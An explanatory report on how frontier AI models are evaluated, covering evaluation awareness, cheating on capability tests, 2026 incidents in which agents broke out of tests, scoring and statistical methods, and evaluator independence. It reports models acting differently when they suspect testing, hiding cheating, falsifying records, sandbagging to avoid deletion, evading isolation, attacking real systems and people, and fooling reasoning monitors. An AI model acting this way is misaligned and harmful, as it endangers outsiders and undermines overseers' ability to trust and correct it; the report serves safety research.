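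A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it has recognized. Opus 4.6 was already much better at identifying evaluations than its disclosures suggested. A Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes how GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. A model with that ability might consider, without leaving any written trace, whether it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internal activity.

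### Effects on propensity tests

Evaluation awareness is the biggest problem for propensity tests, because they are meant to show how a model behaves when nobody is checking. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it.

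*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a large effect of this kind in a newer model, using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included one extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one environment and a few days' work.

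At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They found that all six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*).

Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one both changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated the wrong objective. A model that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might ignore a warning it would respect in real use.

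This may explain why one line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line said that the benchmark measured the agent's behavior, which hinted at the objective as well as announcing a test. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and a difference between the models could also explain the effect.

A model may also behave worse if it decides that nothing in the test is real. After Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI cyber evaluation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

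Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret, since the model may be behaving well only because it recognizes the test. But the OpenAI results suggest that a test that misleads a model about its purpose can exaggerate how often the model misbehaves in real use.

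To correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested, evaluators need to know how much that awareness changes its behavior, and in which direction. An essay by cheema criticizes Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 for offering little or no estimate of either. Evaluators can estimate the effect by altering the model's internal activity during a test so that it is less likely to treat the situation as a test. According to Apollo Research, evaluators used this kind of steering on Mythos Preview.

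OpenAI is starting to directly track how models' behavior differs between tests and real use. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes monitoring models during training and after deployment. Behavior in real use is useful evidence because the model has less reason to think it is being tested, but developers would prefer to find dangerous tendencies before release.

### Effects on capability tests

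There is much less evidence that evaluation awareness lowers scores on capability tests. These tests give the model an explicit goal, such as finding a flag, and training has usually rewarded it for reaching such goals. To lower its score deliberately, a model would have to recognize that it was being tested, have a reason to score low, and hide that it was failing on purpose.

The model that submitted a failing score to avoid deletion shows that a low score can be deliberate when a model sees a reason to fail. But AISI searched its past tests and found some evaluation awareness and no sandbagging. The late-2026 figures for Mythos 5.2 don't measure whether awareness changed the model's score on any capability test. Recognizing a test could even raise a model's score if it leads the model to look for a way to cheat.

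To check whether recognizing a test lowers a model's score, evaluators could give the model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. A higher score without the signs would suggest that it does. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might have recognized the test both times. Evaluators could then train the model on a correct demonstration and see whether its score rises.

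## Whether a high score was earned, and what agents did outside the test

A model that cheats can score higher than its ability warrants. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Taking shortcuts can also lead agents to act outside the test. In 2026, agents in tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models acted against companies and people who had no part in the tests.

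### How AISI looks for cheating

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The definition leaves out intent, so a model that misreads the rules can still be cheating. In a capture-the-flag task, the model is supposed to hack, but only within set limits. Common cheats include searching the internet for the solution, attacking a machine that isn't the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

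AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) studied five models on the institute's cyber tasks, with 475 runs each. AISI did not prompt any of them to cheat. A language model read each run's full record, including reasoning and actions, and flagged suspected cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already found to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, which is fair as long as few false alarms remain.

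GPT-5.4 cheated or tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability and thinks training methods matter more, but five models from two companies are too few to rule out a link.

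These rates count attempts, many of which fail. People at AISI also review the transcripts behind every capability result the institute publishes. As far as AISI knows, no cheating has inflated those results, but its reviewers can rule out only the kinds of cheating they are able to recognize.

Evaluators have to check what a model did as well as what it wrote, because neither its answers about its conduct nor its written reasoning reliably reveals cheating. When AISI asked models about their conduct, they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of its cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

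### Four ways to score a cheating run

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model obtained hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

An invented example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It solves 20 and fails 40 without cheating, and it cheats on the other 40. If testers closed the loopholes and reran those 40, the model would solve 10.

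| Rule for cheating runs | What the rule assumes | Success rate in the example | METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | The model could not have solved the tasks honestly | 20% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Count as successes | The model could have solved them honestly | 60% | More than 270 hours |
| Discard | The model would have done as well as in its honest runs | 33% | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
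| Repair the task and rerun | The repair leaves no other loophole | 30% | None reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This keeps a model from getting credit for work it didn't do, but it can understate what the model could do honestly. In a safety test, understating a model's ability can be more dangerous than overstating it. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

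Counting cheats as successes can instead overstate a model's ability, since a loophole in a test may have no equivalent in real work. At the 131-day doubling time METR estimated in January, going from 11.3 hours to 270 hours would take about 20 months.

Models probably cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise solve, so discarding the runs where they cheated leaves a biased sample. When METR discarded these runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of the resulting interval was more than five years of full-time work.

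Repairing the task and rerunning it gives the most useful answer, but it takes time, and the model may find another loophole. Testers also have to rerun older models on the repaired task before they can compare scores. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the repair may include stating the rules more clearly. If a task has no legitimate solution, testers have to remove it.

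METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and relied little on the test it had designed for the question.

METR was also somewhat reassured by how open the misconduct was, because if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and concealment, it would probably notice worse tendencies too. A later model that misbehaved much less could be harder to interpret, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

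### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face grew out of attempts to cheat on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks that OpenAI was running on models with reduced safeguards. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

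OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but some of those that found the messages refused to join in.

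METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The explanation in OpenAI's first disclosure (2026), that they were looking for solutions to the test, was therefore incomplete. Many agents could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

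Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. A security alert at OpenAI followed on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognize the significance of this. OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on this evaluation. The company estimates that the version it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

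OpenAI paused some training and began isolating its test systems more strictly. It now monitors reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

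The three outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and used AI agents that they describe as often unreliable for much of the analysis. They found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Reviewers who look for cheating in transcripts therefore need a separate log that the agents can't alter.

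### AISI's cyber test

AISI discovered its own incident on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. Internet access was on and the developers' cyber filters were off, as was common in such tests. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

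The activity had begun on July 25. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation in real time, and learned of the problem when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the test. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, partly because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

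AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks can be solved as intended.

The counts are a poor guide to how the models compare. Mythos 5 went outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models never did, but they had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would stay inside the test for nine runs about 12% of the time. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

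In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported that simulations of the incident produced similar behavior in models from other companies, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. In a separate evaluation in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install.

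### Anthropic's disclosures

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cyber tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access.

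Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later realized it had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, it found no others as serious.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September and now thinks the models were biased toward reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 usually kept going and stopped only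 when the evidence was unambiguous.

An internal research model in another of the incidents ended its attack after identifying the target as real. That run made the model look safer than it was, because the model continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less severe behavior. Models ran commands on outside servers, worked around restrictions on data and web access, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and described the real-world impact as minimal.

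Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while generating and performing example tasks on random web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip arrived on July 18, but the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

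Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction when a task can't be completed as given. The company is changing its training and has switched off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

### What the incidents can show

A single well-documented incident shows that an agent can behave this way, but not how often it does. A meaningful rate would count only the runs in which an agent had an opportunity to attack someone. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by all 481 million transcripts, which gives about one in 120 million, does not produce that rate because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no such opportunity.

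The cyber tests also made such behavior more likely, because the models were told to hack, ran without their usual safeguards, and sometimes faced impossible tasks. When OpenAI repeated a version of its test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If a model misbehaved in 20% of test runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or 2,000 cases per million runs. That rate would still apply only to hacking tasks, and most people ask for other things. The false police tip shows that a model can take a harmful action without being told to hack, but it gives little indication of how common this is.

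Researchers can measure a rate in simulations because they control the number of runs. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. They might have stopped on the real internet, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

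Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognize the test. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. But a model might recognize that evaluation as a test too, so the result doesn't rule out the other explanation.

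### Realistic tests and contained ones

AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. Without it, a test can underestimate what a model could do for an attacker. A sealed environment may also make the test easier to recognize, though even a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) can reveal its purpose. In April, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, and the agent identified the institute by name despite countermeasures.

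But open access can make the score on a dangerous test less meaningful, because the model could have looked up the answer. It also puts people at risk who never agreed to take part.

Isolation is safer but can fail. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had tested and validated. Testers can rely less on any single barrier as models get better at hacking. AISI (2026) concluded in its October follow-up that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

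AISI is adding network controls to its cyber ranges to restrict access while keeping the tests realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. The classifier blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects outsiders but leaves the run unfinished, so evaluators again have to decide whether to count it as a failure, discard it or rerun it. False alarms would also end honest attempts.

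A monitor's performance also depends on what it reads. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior.

Testers can also tell the model which systems are off limits. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents included this instruction. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Such an instruction interferes little with a capability test, because the model can still use the intended solution, but it may hide the behavior that a propensity test is meant to measure.

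Evaluators have good reason to remove impossible tasks from capability tests, because these tasks add nothing to the score and seem to push agents toward cheating. However, it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable at all. In a propensity test, an impossible task can show whether a model will stop. Anthropic has added one to its pre-release testing, a capture-the-flag task with no solution inside the permitted scope.

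## Whether results can be checked and repeated

Outsiders can rarely repeat a test of a frontier model exactly. More often they have to run a different test of the same ability or judge the result from the published report. The report may leave out details that would change their conclusion, such as how many attempts the model made or whether its safeguards were on.

### Rerunning a test and replacing it

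A second team that uses the same tasks, model and settings should get about the same score. If the scores differ much, someone probably made a mistake. But rerunning a test repeats its flaws, so a new test of the same ability can be more informative. AISI and Irregular used different cyber tasks and both found large gains from bigger token budgets, so the gains are unlikely to come from a quirk in one set of tasks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) likewise says that outside assessors can confirm a developer's claims or add independent methods.

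Secrecy is the most common obstacle to rerunning a test. If a developer trains on the questions, a high score may reflect memory, so evaluators keep many tasks private. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and checks whether models do worse on them than on the rest. A lower score on equally difficult private tasks would suggest that the model had seen the shared ones. SecureBio also withholds answers from developers and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks. These precautions make the score more trustworthy but keep outsiders from reproducing it.

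The tested model may also be unavailable. Evaluators often test early versions, or versions without safety training, that developers never release. Developers also replace models, sometimes without changing the name, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Some tasks are too dangerous to publish, because a virology question with a full answer, or a working jailbreak, could help an attacker.

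### The STREAM standard

Readers who can't rerun a test have to rely on the report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests that ask models chemical and biological questions, refined with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so few tests need to meet all 28.

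| Category | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat model, which scores would be concerning or reassuring, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, how experts set and checked the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to draw out its ability |
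| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Human baseline | 5 | Who took the test, how they scored, and how their conditions differed from the model's; or why there is no baseline, and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have disproved it, forecasts, the time allowed for review before release, and disagreements |

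For threat relevance, a developer must name the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the model ability that would matter. Saying only that a test measures virology knowledge is not enough. For full credit, the developer must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and give any major limitations.

The developer should also say what each range of scores would mean, and whether it decided this before running the test. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower than this probably lacks expert troubleshooting ability, because the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. For the same reason, a higher score is only weak evidence of that ability, and the model needs more testing.

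When a developer changes a public test, readers need to know what changed. To test its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, into an open-ended one. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change might compare the score with results on the original.

The elicitation criteria help a reader tell whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge or because it refused to answer. The performance criteria show whether a score is an average or the best of several attempts, which made a large difference in AISI's HealthBench runs.

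A human baseline can also be misleading if a report calls the participants "experts" without mentioning the limits they worked under, such as the half hour allowed per question on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The criteria on interpretation cover how a developer draws conclusions about risk from test scores. The developer should report notable disagreements, such as the one among the three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1's help. It should also say how long staff had to study the results before release, since even a careful test is of little use if they have no time to act on the results.

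Each criterion earns one point, half a point or none. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a human baseline in the original benchmark paper earns nothing unless the developer includes it in the report. Developers can withhold dangerous details without losing points if they show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms this in the report. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent model reports with a near-final version of the criteria, then clarified the wording.

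STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a poor test by describing it honestly. A high score can also hide a serious gap. A report that met 20 of 22 applicable criteria would score 91%, but if it left out the exact model version and the safeguards in place, a reader couldn't tell whether the model was unable to answer or refused.

The first version does not fully cover trials with people or attacks on safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be fairly easy. For tests of agents, an extension would have to cover token budgets and the scoring of runs where the model cheated, since both can greatly change a result.

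### Ten runs and what they can show

Some of the uncertainty in a score comes from chance. In AISI's first tests on The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview finished 3. The Wilson interval gives a range of underlying success rates compatible with such a count:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. For 2 successes in 10 runs, its lower limit is −5%, which is impossible.

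| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, first report | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The first two results don't show which model is better. One model succeeded three times and the other twice, which is the smallest gap possible with five successes in 20 attempts. Testers would need about 290 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 20% and 30%. AISI estimates that a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.5 costs about $85, and at that price the runs would cost about $25,000 per model.

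The rise from 3 to 6 successes between versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes in total, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had failed, makes a real improvement more likely.

The confidence intervals for two models' scores can overlap even when the difference between the scores is unlikely to be chance, so it is better to test the difference directly. Testers can also run both models on the same tasks and compare them task by task, so that variation in task difficulty doesn't hide a difference between the models.

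### Repeated runs and clustered tasks

All of these intervals are for one network. Twelve more runs on Zero Energy would narrow the range for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate there, but would provide almost no evidence about its chances on a different network.

The same problem affects large sets of tasks. Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks ten times each and succeeds in half of its 400 runs. Treating every run as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But if the model solves some tasks nearly every time and almost never solves others, the runs on each task largely repeat the same information. The effective number of runs is

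n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per task, and ρ measures how similar runs on the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than runs on different tasks) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.6, the 400 runs are worth only about 62 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 12 points. Unlimited reruns of the same 40 tasks would raise the effective number only to 67. To learn how the model does on tasks of this kind in general, testers need more tasks. Groups of similar tasks cause the same difficulty, because a model that can solve one can often solve the others.

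UK AISI's HiBayES framework analyses test results with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates several levels at once, such as individual tasks and the groups they belong to. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how institutes from several countries used it in a test of agents. In a simple version, the log-odds of success equal the AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and task difficulties vary around their group's average.

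The estimate for each task then draws on results from similar tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on a family of tasks but fails both attempts at one of them. Two failures are weak evidence that it can never do that task. If the family's record counts as much as five runs, the estimate for the task is 3 successes in 7, or 43%. If the model instead fails all of 50 attempts, the estimate falls to about 5%, because the direct evidence outweighs the family's record. With few runs, the estimate depends heavily on the weight given to the family's record, so a report should give the assumptions as well as the final interval.

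### Errors by AI graders

Running a test more times reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't correct a biased grader. In the joint exercise, two AI graders judged whether agents had behaved safely in tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most of the nine languages, the AI graders were more lenient than the reviewers because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

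A disagreement rate alone doesn't show how far off a score is. Suppose 40% of runs are safe, and a lenient grader passes 95% of the safe ones and 35% of the unsafe ones. It disagrees with people about 23% of the time but reports that 59% of the runs are safe. A grader that made equal numbers of mistakes in both directions could disagree just as often and still report 40%.

Testers can correct for these errors by having people grade a random sample. In the example, subtracting the 35% false-pass rate from 59% and dividing by the difference between the two pass rates (95% and 35%) gives the true figure of 40%. But the sample has to be large enough to measure both error rates, and those rates may differ between models. A new model that writes more persuasive explanations could be wrongly passed more often, and so look safer than its predecessor when it isn't. UK AISI concluded that the AI graders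 could give a rough indication but not yet reliably replace people in judging what agents did.

### Small differences in method

The exercise was the third by an international network of government institutes. The first two, in November 2024 and February 2025, showed that small changes in method can greatly change the results. In the third, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks, starting from the same settings and then varying them.

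One setting was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other, so a comparison at a high temperature would have favored the second model. The institutes recommend trying different settings for each model on a few representative tasks before the full test.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes. One model stopped early, while the other often reached the limit but made little use of the extra tokens. The newer models in AISI's 2026 study kept improving at far higher limits, though on a different set of cyber tasks.

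Translation can also make test results hard to interpret. To translate a task, testers have to translate some of the agent's tools too, and decide whether to translate the tools' names. If an agent does worse in Korean than in English, the cause could be a weaker grasp of Korean or a badly translated tool.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts, which record an agent's messages, actions and results, often show why a model failed, which a score alone doesn't. In the joint exercise, the two models ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed. For example, a model that fails 60 of 100 tasks scores 40%. If it ran into faults on 24 of the failed tasks (40%), and the faults caused all 24 failures, it would have scored 64% without them.

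The faults did not make the tasks impossible, and the institutes thought more capable models would probably have worked around them. Leaving out the 24 tasks would raise the model's score to 53%, but might hide a real weakness in dealing with obstacles. Repairing the machines and rerunning the tasks would be more informative.

UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports a larger study, in which agents based on nine models made 6,390 runs at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half their turns, although AISI had told them to use one in every turn. Several gave up on difficult tasks, in effect calling them unsolvable in about 30% of their messages.

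Some of these failures had little to do with hacking ability. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts but a filter blocks another 30%, it succeeds in 43% of the attempts that the filter doesn't block. The 43% figure is a better estimate of its ability if the filter blocks easy and hard tasks equally often. Giving up is harder to classify, because a different prompt might keep the agent working but might not help it find the flaw.

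Some of these transcripts are as long as a novel, so people can't read thousands of them closely. AI can search them for refusals or faults, but people still need to check its findings on a sample of transcripts, including some where it found nothing wrong.

### Who counts as independent

Readers who can't see transcripts or private tasks have to trust the people who can. To address this, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist.

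SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety training or filters and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It sometimes lets companies cover the cost of a test, but never on condition of a particular result. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see its reports before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavorable.

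In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. The checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One evaluator in METR's October assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the checklist question was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, but the checklist alone would not have revealed the conflict.

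AEF-1 also says that the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator. It does not expressly prohibit control by a competitor, though it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake. This gap matters because a company's competitor may invest in its evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as an outside assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, but there is no public evidence that it controls the company.

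Asking about recent jobs and offers would be an easy improvement. Banning everyone with past ties would be harder, because many people with the necessary expertise have worked at AI companies. As a compromise, American heart associations let panel members with ties to a competing product discuss their medical guidelines but not vote on the recommendations affected.

Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may soften its findings to be invited back, even if the AI company doesn't pay it. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

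### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

The letter also says that evaluators working inside companies should have the same access as highly privileged employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Anthropic said that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, but that outside evaluators could examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

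Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. But a reader who sees only published reviews cannot know whether a company with a veto has blocked others.

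For the October assessment, Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information and used it heavily, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and say whether its findings depended significantly on it. The earlier review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while for this one METR saw far more confidential information. More access can therefore make a conclusion better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

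The right to redact any non-public information is also broader than the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends. The letter would allow redaction only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. It also recommends that companies bring in several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. If two teams reached different conclusions from the same hidden evidence, readers would at least learn that the evidence was open to interpretation.

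OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

### Publishing hazardous results

Testers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A detailed account of where a model succeeded could show an attacker which steps to hand to the model, and published tasks can end up in the training data of later models. Even a score alone might draw attention to a dangerous use that few people had considered.

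Evidence should be open because outsiders can't find mistakes in evidence they never see. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments. Cotra was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, for which no settled methods exist. A financial auditor can check private accounts against established rules, but an evaluator in this field often has to decide what the evidence means as well as whether it is accurate.

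Developers can often publish enough for others to judge a test without publishing its dangerous parts. The number of questions, the grading method, the human baseline and the uncertainty in the results would rarely help anyone make a weapon. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute recommends being as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but withholding hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks.

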